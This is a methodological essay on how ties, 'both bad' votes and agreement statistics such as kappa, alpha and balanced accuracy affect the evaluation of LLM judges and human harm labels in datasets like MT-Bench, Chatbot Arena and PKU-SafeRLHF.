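| GPT-4 and a person, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, follow-up | 67% | 82% |
| Two random raters | 33% | 50% |

The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4 reached over 80% agreement, the same level as between people. Agreement exceeds 80% only when ties are dropped. The comparison with people holds whether ties are dropped or included, although on the follow-up with ties included, people agreed with each other slightly more often than with GPT-4.

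The published percentages and vote totals are enough to estimate the four kinds of outcome for the first question.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 730 | 388 |
| Opposite winners | 129 | 91 |
| One tie and one winner | 328 | 176 |
| Both tie | 156 | 66 |
| Total | 1,343 | 721 |

From these counts, giving ties half credit would put agreement at 78% between GPT-4 and a person and 75% between two people. Breaking ties at random would give 72% and 71%. GPT-4's four-point lead when ties are dropped would therefore shrink to about one point if undecided raters had to guess.

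Ties made up about 21% of people's votes on the first question and about 22% on the follow-up. Those rates depend partly on the study's design. The instructions asked people to use the tie button sparingly. People could also skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, so some of the hardest comparisons may be missing from the agreement calculation.

GPT-4's ties also have a different meaning from people's. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted. A person's tie means they saw no clear winner, but GPT-4's may mean it chose whichever answer came first. If ties are included, these two kinds of tie count as agreement. Dropping ties excludes the pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself, so its inconsistency doesn't lower the agreement rate.

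This matters when the rule is used to compare judges. Zheng and colleagues also tested three models on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models.

| Judge | Ties included | Ties dropped | Votes left after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-4 led the other two judges by 10 or 11 points with ties included, but by only 3 or 4 with ties dropped. The other judges looked nearly as good because more of their comparisons had been removed. Zheng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 chose one of the two answers far more often. A paper that drops ties should report how many comparisons are left.

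Newer models have not improved much on GPT-4's 85%. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found that their agreement with people on MT-Bench ranged from 79% to 85%. The two studies' figures aren't strictly comparable, because Norman and colleagues drop only the comparisons that people called a tie, while Zheng and colleagues also drop the judge's ties. But if two people agree on only 81% or 82% of their decisive votes, even a much better judge could not score much higher on this benchmark.

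### A gap of 34 to 41 points

Most of the gap between percent agreement and kappa ("kappa deflation") that Norman and colleagues found on RewardBench was the judge's error rate. On MT-Bench, they report a much larger gap of 34 to 41 percentage points and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

Chance correction alone can't produce that result. For any value of percent agreement (Po) and expected agreement (Pe),

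Po − kappa = (1 − Po) × Pe / (1 − Pe)

If people and the judge each choose evenly between two answers, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 1/2, and an observed agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.70. With three equally common labels, Pe is 1/3 and the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.775. Kappa is therefore 15 points below agreement in the first case and 7.5 points below in the second. At the same agreement, a kappa of 0.48 would require a Pe of 0.71. With two labels, both raters would have to favor the same one, each using it about 83% of the time.

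If two raters use labels at the same rates, chance agreement is lowest for a given number of labels when the labels are evenly split. Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench's labels as balanced among A, B and tie, and put chance agreement at about one third. They mistakenly attribute the large gap to this balance, arguing that balanced labels raise chance agreement.

A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The percentage excludes comparisons that people called ties. The paper doesn't state whether kappa also excludes them, but its appendix lists "Tie" among the MT-Bench labels and describes the agreement values as covering the full benchmark. If kappa includes ties, a judge that rarely declares one disagrees with people on almost all of those comparisons.

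This is an inference, but the published numbers allow a fairly strict test. Suppose people call a share t of comparisons a tie, the judge never does, and votes otherwise split evenly between A and B. If m is the judge's agreement with people on the remaining comparisons, then

kappa on all comparisons = (2m − 1) × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

Based on the 2023 figures, t is about 0.22. The next table compares the resulting predictions with the published values for five of the judges and includes Krippendorff's alpha as a second check.

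| Judge | Agreement without human ties | Predicted kappa | Published kappa | Predicted alpha | Published alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.809 | 0.395 | 0.396 | 0.377 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.421 | 0.423 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.832 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.407 | 0.418 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.845 | 0.441 | 0.486 | 0.424 | 0.477 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.446 | 0.511 | 0.429 | 0.506 |

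For the first two judges, the predictions are within 0.002 of the published kappas. All 21 published kappas are at or above the prediction, as expected if some judges sometimes declared a tie where people did.

The alphas also support the explanation. With 2,391 comparisons, kappa and alpha should be almost identical unless the judge and people use the labels at different rates. They match to three decimal places on RewardBench, but on MT-Bench alpha is lower for every judge. The difference is smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the highest kappa, so it probably declared ties more often than the other judges.

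Results from 2023 show the same pattern. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time with ties dropped and 66% with ties included. The 66% corresponds to a three-label kappa of about 0.48, the value that Norman and colleagues pair with 85%.

If this explanation is right, about half of the "deflation" comes from adding tied comparisons back. For a judge that never ties and matches 85% of people's decisive votes, including people's ties lowers agreement to 66%, and correcting for chance then gives a kappa of 0.45. Both 85% and 0.45 are correct, but they cover different sets of comparisons. On the decisive votes alone, kappa is 0.70. A reader who sees 85% and 0.45 side by side will think that chance accounts for the whole difference.

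How ties are counted also affects which judge looks better. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 match people's decisive votes almost equally often, but their kappas are 0.440 and 0.486. The difference probably reflects how the judges handle pairs that people found equal. A developer who only wants to know which of two responses people prefer has little reason to choose DeepSeek because of its higher kappa.

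### When the judge seems to agree more than people do

*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. People compared two slides at a time and could choose either one or a tie. Of their 4,270 votes, 1,280 (30%) were ties. An LLM judge scored each slide out of 100, and people chose the slide it scored higher in 72% of the 2,990 decisive votes. The paper notes that this exceeds the 59% agreement between people.

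The 59% agreement between people is comparable to the judge's 72% agreement with people only if both figures leave out ties. The 59% probably counts them, unless it comes from a small or unusually difficult set of comparisons. If two people who both pick a winner agree 59% of the time, even a judge that always sided with the majority would match at most about 71% of individual votes on the same comparisons (0.5 + 0.5 × √(2 × 0.59 − 1) = 0.71). This judge matched 72%, despite matching only 47% of the votes on pairs whose scores differed by less than two points.

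If the 59% agreement figure counts ties, the comparison with the judge could go the other way. In the MT-Bench data, when one person declared a tie, a second person did so about 43% of the time on first questions and 53% on follow-ups. If ReFigBench's raters behaved similarly and tied on 30% of comparisons, both would tie on 13–16%. To reach 59% overall, they would have to agree on 77–87% of the comparisons where both picked a winner, which is more than the judge's 72%.

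Even a comparison between those two figures would be slightly unfair to the judge. Human agreement would cover only pairs on which both people had a preference, while the judge had to choose on pairs that a second person might have called a tie. A fairer test would calculate all the figures on pairs where two people voted and both picked a winner. A separate three-label comparison could allow the judge to call ties. Fan and colleagues already treat score differences below two points as ties, so they could use the same cutoff here.

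### Ties gather in close comparisons

Ties are more common when two models are closely matched, so dropping them changes what the sample represents as well as shrinking it. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes per pair. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs, but 21.1% across those in which each model won between 40% and 60% of the decisive votes. The correlation between the tie rate and the size of the winner's lead was −0.575.

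These figures describe pairs of models, not individual comparisons. Two models can win equally often because their answers are usually alike, or because each is much better on half of the questions. Lee's result therefore doesn't prove the dropped comparisons are the hardest, but other evidence suggests they are. On MT-Bench, people were at least twice as likely to declare a tie when another person had declared one on the same comparison, so ties cluster on particular comparisons.

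LLM judges have more trouble with closely matched models too. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first on 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude. They count inconsistent verdicts as ties, so dropping ties also removes many of the judge's close comparisons. With ties dropped, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for the most evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal.

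Dropping ties therefore probably makes raters look more reliable than they would be on the full set of comparisons. The tie rate alone doesn't show how large this effect is. Suppose half of the comparisons involve evenly matched models, with 70% agreement on decisive votes and a 21% tie rate. The other half involve unequal models, with 95% agreement and an 11% tie rate. If raters declare ties independently, dropping them raises average agreement only from 82.5% to 84%. The distortion would be larger only if individual comparisons within each half also differed.

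Researchers can measure the distortion from dropping ties by collecting at least three votes per comparison. They would set one vote aside and keep the comparisons where the other two votes both pick a winner. They would then calculate agreement between those two votes, once for comparisons where the set-aside vote was a tie and once for the rest. If agreement is much lower where the set-aside vote was a tie, the figure with ties dropped describes only the easier part of the data.

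Ties affect estimates of which model is better as well as estimates of agreement. Lee counted each tie as half a vote for each model and recalculated the winner's lead (its win rate minus 50%). At the 10th percentile, the lead fell from 13.3 to 10.5 percentage points, and the number of votes needed to detect it reliably rose from 186 to 300. This increase is probably overstated, because the calculation treats half-votes as though they varied as much as full ones. With a tie rate of 21%, a test that allowed for their smaller variation would need about 235 votes, 186 of them decisive.

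One way to avoid these choices is to forbid ties. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) recommends this for experiments that place images on a quality scale, because ties make the modelling harder and usually require more data. The method needs raters to disagree on some close pairs, since it estimates how far apart two images are from the share of votes each receives.

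Forced choice is less suitable when each pair gets only one vote, as in much preference data. A guess between two equally harmless responses then looks the same as a considered preference, so nobody can remove it later. If raters may declare ties, researchers can drop them, split them or break them at random afterwards. They can calculate agreement under any of these rules if the paper includes the full three-by-three table.

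## What does a "both bad" vote say, and how should it be scored?

A rater who votes "tie" only compares two responses, while one who votes "both bad" also judges that neither meets a standard. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's parcels without leaving a trace. Two polite refusals are equally harmless, and two sets of working instructions may be equally harmful. If raters can choose only A, B or "tie", the dataset records both pairs the same way.

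*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models the difference between a both-bad vote and an ordinary tie. In its model, each voter perceives a quality for each answer and has a minimum standard. The vote is both-bad if even the better answer falls below that standard, whereas an ordinary tie depends on the gap in quality between the two answers. So two raters who would rank every pair identically can still disagree about both-bad votes if one has a higher standard.

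### What a merged tie label hides

In the previous section's 200 comparisons, both raters declared a tie on 20. Suppose they could have chosen between "both safe" and "both harmful" on those 20, and had voted as follows.

| | Rater 2: both safe | Rater 2: both harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: both safe | 5 | 5 |
| Rater 1: both harmful | 5 | 5 |

The raters agree on 120 of the 200 comparisons (0.60) with a single tie label and on 110 (0.55) with two. In half of the 20 comparisons that both raters called ties, they disagreed about whether the model had produced two harmful responses or none, which is as often as they would have disagreed by tossing coins. Overall agreement drops by only five points because these joint ties are a tenth of the sample.

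If each rater's 50 ties split evenly between the two labels, kappa falls from 0.39 to 0.35. It would have risen if the raters had chosen the same label for at least 17 of the 20 items they both called ties, because separate labels also lower chance agreement.

### How four datasets record such pairs

Anthropic's harmlessness data come from forced choice, so annotators had to vote against one response even when both were refusals or both were dangerous. The 63% agreement discussed earlier doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

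In *Aya Model*, which presents a multilingual language model, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) gave annotators two tie labels to use sparingly. "Both good" was for responses that followed the guidelines about equally well, and "both bad" was for pairs in which neither response could fulfil the task. Annotators rated harm separately, labelling single responses to harmful requests and counting a refusal as harmless. Under these instructions, two refusals of the same harmful request would be "both bad" in a comparison but harmless in the harm ratings, so the votes can't be interpreted unless "bad" is defined.

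Üstün and colleagues measured agreement on the comparisons by having people rate 100 ordinary prompts again in each of five languages. Agreement averaged 67.4% and Cohen's kappa 0.38. The published tables don't separate "both good" ties from "both bad" ties, so they don't show whether annotators could tell the two apart.

Chatbot Arena users can vote for either answer, "tie" or "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the last two as options for users who are unsure, but someone who rejects both answers may be certain. Users may also choose "both are bad" because both models refused, so the vote doesn't measure harm. Users write their own prompts and normally cast the only vote on the resulting pair, so ordinary Arena data can't show how often two people would agree.

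*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for safety training, avoids the problem by asking annotators more questions. They label each response safe or unsafe, then choose the more helpful response and, separately, the safer one. In one published example, a user asks how to break into a government database. Both responses are labelled "unsafe" and "severe harm", but the annotators still marked response B as safer and response A as more helpful. Anyone using the data can find pairs of harmful responses from the safety labels. However, a pair in which both responses fail on accuracy counts as invalid and is dropped from the data.

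Ji and colleagues report agreement of 82–88% between different groups of checkers, including crowdworkers, researchers and GPT-4. They don't specify which label these figures cover, and they don't report agreement between two crowdworkers. Annotators also saw GPT-4's suggested labels and reasoning before deciding, and batches that failed inspection were sent back for relabelling. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often independent raters would agree.

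*BeaverTails* (2023), a sibling dataset with the same two stages, is more informative. Its crowdworkers agreed on 81.7% of safety labels but on only 60.9% of harmlessness preferences. With 55% of responses labelled unsafe, the safety agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63. If raters chose between two options, the preference agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.22. A plausible reason for the gap is that many pairs contained two safe or two harmful responses, so raters had little basis for a preference. Calculating preference agreement separately for each combination of safety labels would test this.

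When both responses in a pair are harmful, the one marked "chosen" in the training data is harmful too. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) report that GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. That figure comes from one judge and one policy. *CourtGuard* found that some of the dataset's labels flipped under a stricter policy, mainly for borderline responses that presented facts relevant to harm in a neutral way. But even if the percentage were much lower, developers couldn't assume that chosen responses are safe.

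### What draws mean in arena voting

Arena's rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena records a draw as one win and one loss, which pulls the two ratings together. If both-bad votes count as draws, two failures have the same effect on the ratings as two successes.

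Tang and colleagues questioned whether a draw means that two models are equally good. They ran four rating systems on about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets and skipped the rating updates for draws. This made predictions of later votes 0.5–3.0% more accurate in relative terms, even though the test still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help. In a sample of 3,000 requests that GPT-4.1 rated for difficulty and objectivity, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

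Their explanation is that both models tend to succeed on easy requests. That would explain "tie" votes but not "both are bad" votes, and their draws probably include both. Draws made up 30–40% of their datasets. In the Arena log that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% of votes were ordinary ties and 17.0% were both-bad votes, and the total of 35.7% falls within that range.

Merging ties and both-bad votes could hide opposite patterns. If harder requests produce fewer ties and more both-bad votes, the share of draws might barely change, which could explain why Tang and colleagues found no clear effect at the higher difficulty levels. Merging might also explain why the gap between two models' ratings hardly predicted draws in their data, whereas Lee found more ties between closely matched models. Both explanations are untested, but anyone with the original four-button votes could check them.

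How ties are handled may matter little for model rankings. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.999 between their main ratings and ratings that left out all ties. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a ranking method for LLM judges, scores every tie as half a win. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a safety team needs to know whether both models failed.

Both-bad votes also drift over time. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of both-bad votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from votes that would otherwise have picked a winner. Ties stayed level. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes also stayed level. The rise persisted after the researchers allowed for changes in the prompts and the website, and it appeared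 when they compared the same voter on the same pair of models at different times. (They identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may have been several people.)

When Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to correct each model's results, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. The votes concern general quality, and standards for harm may drift differently or not at all. But if they drift, two raters who label the same pairs months apart will disagree more about "both harmful" even if their preferences match. A project can check for this by including some of the same pairs in every batch.

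### Four unordered labels

The simplest way to score the votes is to treat "A", "B", "both safe" and "both harmful" as four unordered labels and calculate kappa or alpha. This requires no weights, and it counts a disagreement when one rater votes "both safe" and another votes "both harmful". Researchers can also report specific agreement on "both harmful". In the invented example, with each rater's ties evenly divided, that agreement is only 0.20, which readers could not guess from the overall 0.55.

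The labels overlap, which is a weakness. A rater who thinks both responses are harmful, but A less so, could reasonably answer "A" or "both harmful". In Chen and colleagues' data, the additional both-bad votes came from decisive votes, so voters do seem to switch between these two kinds of answer.

*RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) has a similar overlap. Its annotators compared explanations of misogynistic text and could answer "tie" if some or all were "similarly good or similarly flawed", or "none" if all were wrong. Equally wrong explanations fit both answers. Kappa for preference was only 0.29 in Italian and 0.33 in English, although the overlap may not be the main cause of the low agreement.

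Guidelines can remove the ambiguity by requiring raters to choose "both harmful" whenever both responses break the policy. The dataset then does not record which response the rater thought was worse.

### Alpha with chosen distances

Alpha can give each pair of conflicting labels its own weight. One way to set the weights is to read a vote for A as "A is safe and B is harmful", and a vote for B as the reverse, then use the fraction of the two responses on which the raters' safety verdicts conflict. Votes for A and B conflict on both responses, as do "both safe" and "both harmful", so these disagreements get a weight of 1. A vote for A or B conflicts with either "both" label on only one response, so that disagreement gets a weight of 0.5.

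With these weights, alpha for the 200 comparisons is 0.40. The next table changes only the weight for "both safe" against "both harmful".

| Weight | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 0 (merged tie label) | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.24 |

A team that considers missed harm especially serious could defend a weight of 2 or 4. The people responsible for the safety policy should choose the weight, since it depends on how serious different mistakes are. They must choose it before anyone sees the votes, so that researchers can't pick whichever weight gives the best result. The paper should also report the weights.

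Standard weights involve the same choice, but less visibly. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports an average quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.681 for people comparing two images. Its tie label covers images that are "similarly valid or similarly invalid", so two people count as agreeing even if one finds both images valid and the other finds both invalid. If "tie" lies midway between the two images, quadratic weights count a disagreement between a tie and a vote for one image a quarter as much as a disagreement between opposite votes. On the 200 comparisons, these weights give 0.53, and linear weights give 0.47.

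A vote for A doesn't show whether A was acceptable, and no choice of weights solves this more basic problem. Suppose one rater picks A as the less harmful of two harmful responses and the other answers "both harmful". Both raters think both responses are harmful, but alpha counts their votes as half a disagreement.

### Separate figures for safety and preference

Raters can instead label each response safe or unsafe and then choose the less harmful one, with agreement reported separately for each task. If every vote for A in the example meant "A is safe and B is harmful", the raters would agree on 280 of the 400 safety labels, for a kappa of 0.40. That matches the weighted alpha above, so safety labels give the same result without weights in the one case where the weights are fully justified.

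*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use people's stated preferences, had two annotators mark every reply they found acceptable. Both found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, and at least one found none in 46. The annotators therefore made 66 "none acceptable" judgments in total, of which 40 matched, giving a specific agreement of 0.61. Having raters judge each reply separately makes their disagreement about bad responses measurable, though it doesn't remove it.

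They can also show which judgment has low agreement. *RAGing Against Misogyny* reports agreement on faithfulness, or how well an explanation sticks to its source material, separately from agreement on preference, which reveals a difference that a single combined score would have hidden. Kappa was higher for faithfulness than for preference in both languages, ranging from 0.51 to 0.71 in Italian and from 0.42 to 0.50 in English.

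The main drawback is cost, because each pair needs three judgments instead of one. Researchers can't save money by inferring the comparison from separate ratings. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowdworkers agreed 57.3% of the time when they compared responses, but only 44.2% when they scored each one separately. Separate scores left 19.5% of pairs tied, compared with 8.5% for direct comparison. A scale with only "safe" and "unsafe" would probably leave many more ties.

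For new harmlessness data, the extra judgments are worth collecting because researchers can convert them into the four labels later but can't recover them from a four-label vote. Researchers can also calculate preference agreement separately for pairs with two safe responses, two unsafe ones, or one of each. Low agreement may matter little when both responses are safe, but for pairs with one of each it would mean that raters often prefer a response they themselves called unsafe, or that they disagree about which response is unsafe.

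## Do labels with a higher coefficient serve training and evaluation better?

Teams use harm labels to train models and filters, and to measure how often a model misbehaves. Labels with a kappa of 0.8 may not do either job better than labels with a kappa of 0.6, because a coefficient doesn't show whether the disagreements follow a pattern or whether all the raters make the same errors.

### Random and systematic disagreement

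Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested this with simulated data, for which they knew the correct labels. They generated 3,000 items with a single feature and five roughly equally common labels, then added errors to imitate a human rater. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the flawed labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items twice, once against the flawed labels, which is the only test possible with real data, and once against the correct ones.

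They repeated this at many error levels, with kappas from 0 to 1. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the flawed ones. Random errors contain no pattern to learn, so even labels with a very low kappa did little harm.

When the simulated rater instead overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. Below a certain kappa, the network's measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy, because the test labels had the same fault. That kappa was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the label very strongly, but could be above 0.80 when the feature predicted it weakly. Labels that pass the strictest common cutoff can therefore still make a classifier look better than it is.

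The same thing can happen with harm labels. Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses give dangerous instructions, 180 give safe advice about medicines, and 320 are safe responses on other topics. In team 1, each rater independently mislabels a random 10% of each kind. In team 2, one rater makes no mistakes, and the other's only mistake is to mark all the medical advice unsafe. In both teams, the raters agree on 82% of responses and Cohen's kappa is 0.64.

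Each team then trains a filter that learns the most common label for each of the three kinds of response. Team 2 uses the labels from the rater who distrusts medical advice.

| | Team 1: random errors | Team 2: systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa between raters | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Filter's accuracy against the rater's labels | 90% | 100% |
| Filter's real accuracy | 100% | 82% |

Team 2's filter blocks 36% of the safe responses, and its test results don't show this. The cause is one rater's consistent habit of mislabelling, rather than that rater's higher error rate. If team 1's raters mislabelled a random 18% of responses, their filter would still learn the right label for all three kinds. If team 2's careful rater adopted the other's habit, kappa would rise to 1 without improving the filter.

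The example understates the harm random errors can do, because it has only three kinds of response and the filter is trained on plenty of labels for each. A large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset can memorise individual mistakes.

Random errors also harm measurement more than training. Suppose 2% of a model's responses are unsafe and raters mislabel a random 10% of all responses. They will report an unsafe rate of 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%, almost six times the true rate. Collecting more labels of the same quality would narrow the confidence interval around 11.6% without moving the estimate closer to 2%.

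Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's. This can't work when the only labels are safe and unsafe, because on these items one rater's label always determines the other's. Even with more labels, the test has to account for the two labels never matching on these items. For binary labels, a team can instead count disagreements by direction and by kind of response. Team 1's 180 disagreements would split about evenly between the two directions and occur at the same rate in all three kinds of response. Team 2's would all be in one direction and about medicines.

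### Consistency and position bias

A judge can also agree with itself for bad reasons. Test-retest reliability measures how consistently a judge repeats its verdicts on the same items. Norman and colleagues measured it for 16 LLM judges on MT-Bench, using three to five runs per item. They also showed each pair of responses in both orders to measure position bias, which is how far the judge's rate of picking the first position is from one half. An unbiased judge should pick the first position half of the time because each response comes first once.

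Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 models, at 0.992, and the highest position bias, at 0.192. That bias means it picked one position about 69% of the time. If it always chose a winner, its verdict must have changed on at least 38% of pairs when the order was swapped. This estimate is rough because the published figures are not all consistent. The same arithmetic gives Llama 3.3 70B a minimum of 11%, but its reported rate of changed verdicts is 7.7%. Ties may account for the difference.

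Much of the judges' consistency comes from the temperature setting. Norman and colleagues ran them at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output almost every time. Studies they cite found that over 95% of verdicts were identical at that setting, and as few as 70% at temperature 1. A judge that always picked the first response would score 1 for consistency.

Only two of the 16 judges combined a test-retest reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10, and the less extreme of the two, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.988 and 0.125. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as consistent (0.977) with a bias of only 0.038. The paper therefore goes too far when it describes the most reproducible judges as "among the least valid". It also calls the combination of high reliability and high bias a paradox, but repeating a test in the same order provides no evidence about position bias,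 so a team has to swap the order as well.

### What 112 raters per conversation can show

Data can be very stable even when agreement is low. For the 2023 dataset DICES, crowdworkers discussed sensitive topics with Google's LaMDA chatbot. A separate group of 112 people then rated the chatbot's responses in all 350 conversations on five criteria: harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and polarisation. A response counts as unsafe if a rater thought it failed on any criterion.

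*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) measured how well individual ratings tracked the share of all 112 people who called a conversation unsafe. The median person's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with that share, and the middle half of people ranged from 0.44 to 0.58. The average rating of three randomly chosen people had a correlation of 0.72 with it. When the raters were split randomly into two halves, the two averages had a correlation of 0.95 with each other.

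These figures imply a correlation of about 0.25 between two individual raters. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to the number of ratings in it, gives 0.25 when applied to the 0.95, and from there it predicts both the 0.51 and the 0.72. When there are only two possible labels, a positive kappa can't exceed the correlation, so the average kappa between two raters was probably no higher than 0.25, and the labels would fail any of the usual cutoffs.

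The formula also shows how well the averages of two separate panels should match.

| Raters in each panel | Expected correlation between panels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.80 |
| 56 | 0.95 |

Kappa and alpha measure the reliability of one person's label, so they suit a dataset with one label per item. They understate the reliability of an average of many people's labels. James describes a framework called k-rater reliability, which measures the agreement between such aggregated labels.

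Disagreement can also be informative. If 56 of 112 people call a conversation unsafe, two people picked at random will agree only about half the time, but another 112 people like them would probably split in a similar way. The split shows a developer that the conversation is contentious, which a majority label would hide. It is stable only for a similar mix of people, though. An earlier analysis, which Movva and colleagues cite, found that raters from different groups judged the conversations differently and that white men were more likely to call them safe.

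Movva and colleagues also asked five language models to rate the conversations. GPT-4 did best. Its safe or unsafe verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the average rating from the 112 people, which was higher than for 81% of the individual raters but well below the 0.72 for three people. The models have since been superseded, but the study's findings about the errors are still useful.

GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe. In 17 of these, the user asked for advice and the chatbot gave an innocuous answer. It also called 21 conversations unsafe that most people called safe, and 15 of those involved a biased statement or a neutral reply to a hateful one. Two thirds of its 48 conflicts with the majority therefore fit one of two patterns. The average of 112 people is so stable that noise in the human ratings can't explain these conflicts. A filter trained on GPT-4's labels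 would probably learn both patterns, even though GPT-4 tracked the average better than most people did.

### Comparing a judge with a reference

A statistic should treat two crowdworkers from the same pool alike, because neither one's label is assumed to be correct and a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong. A team that validates an LLM judge usually has a reference label for each item that it treats as correct, such as the consensus of several experts. It can then count the unsafe responses that the judge misses separately from the safe ones that it flags. Kappa combines these two kinds of error into one number, which would be the same if the judge's labels and the reference labels were swapped.

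Treating one label as correct is a problem when an item has more than one defensible label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a forced choice, in which the rater picks one label, and a response set, in which the rater selects every reasonable label.

Suppose people consider 40 of 100 responses clearly unsafe, 40 clearly safe and 20 open to either label. When they must choose, they call all 20 safe. A strict judge agrees with people about which labels are acceptable for each response, but calls the 20 unsafe when it must choose. A lenient judge calls the 20 safe, but also calls 10 of the clearly unsafe responses safe.

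| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice agreement with people | 80% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Clearly unsafe responses missed | 0 | 10 |
| Response sets that match people's | 100% | at most 90% |

The lenient judge scores higher on both forced-choice agreement and kappa because it resolves the open cases, where two answers are defensible, the way people do. But its 10 misses are real errors, while the strict judge differs from people only on the open cases.

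The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by their forced-choice agreement with people performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. On a safe-or-unsafe question, adding a third option for "either is reasonable" would collect the same information as a response set.

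Someone still has to decide how to treat the open cases. Guerdan and colleagues test judges on filtering a model's output and on estimating how often the output has some property. Both tasks require a cutoff for how many people must find a label reasonable before it counts, and the researchers call this cutoff a policy decision.

### Balanced accuracy

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement coefficients measure the wrong thing when a correct label exists, because correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. It also objects that kappa depends on prevalence. It recommends balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of violations caught) and specificity (the share of acceptable responses cleared).

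One example in the paper compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. The paper doesn't report kappas, but they can be calculated from its counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Percent agreement with the reference | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

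The argument for judge A concerns comparisons between models. If a model's true violation rate is x, a judge reports

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), known as Youden's J. Judge A's J is 0.61 and judge B's is 0.49, so a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 6.1 points with judge A and 4.9 with judge B. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

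Kappa is closely related to J. If p is the share of violations in the reference and q the share that the judge reports, then

kappa = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

When half of the reference items are violations, this simplifies to J. On such a set, kappa would be 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B, so it would rank judge A higher, as balanced accuracy does. The two statistics can rank judges differently only when the reference set is unbalanced. In forced-choice comparisons with a random order, the labels are balanced, and Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy there.

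J ignores sampling noise. Judge A raises more false alarms, which make its reported rates vary more from sample to sample. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 5% and 10%, at the 5% significance level. It would need about 2,600 responses per model with either judge, so judge A's advantage disappears.

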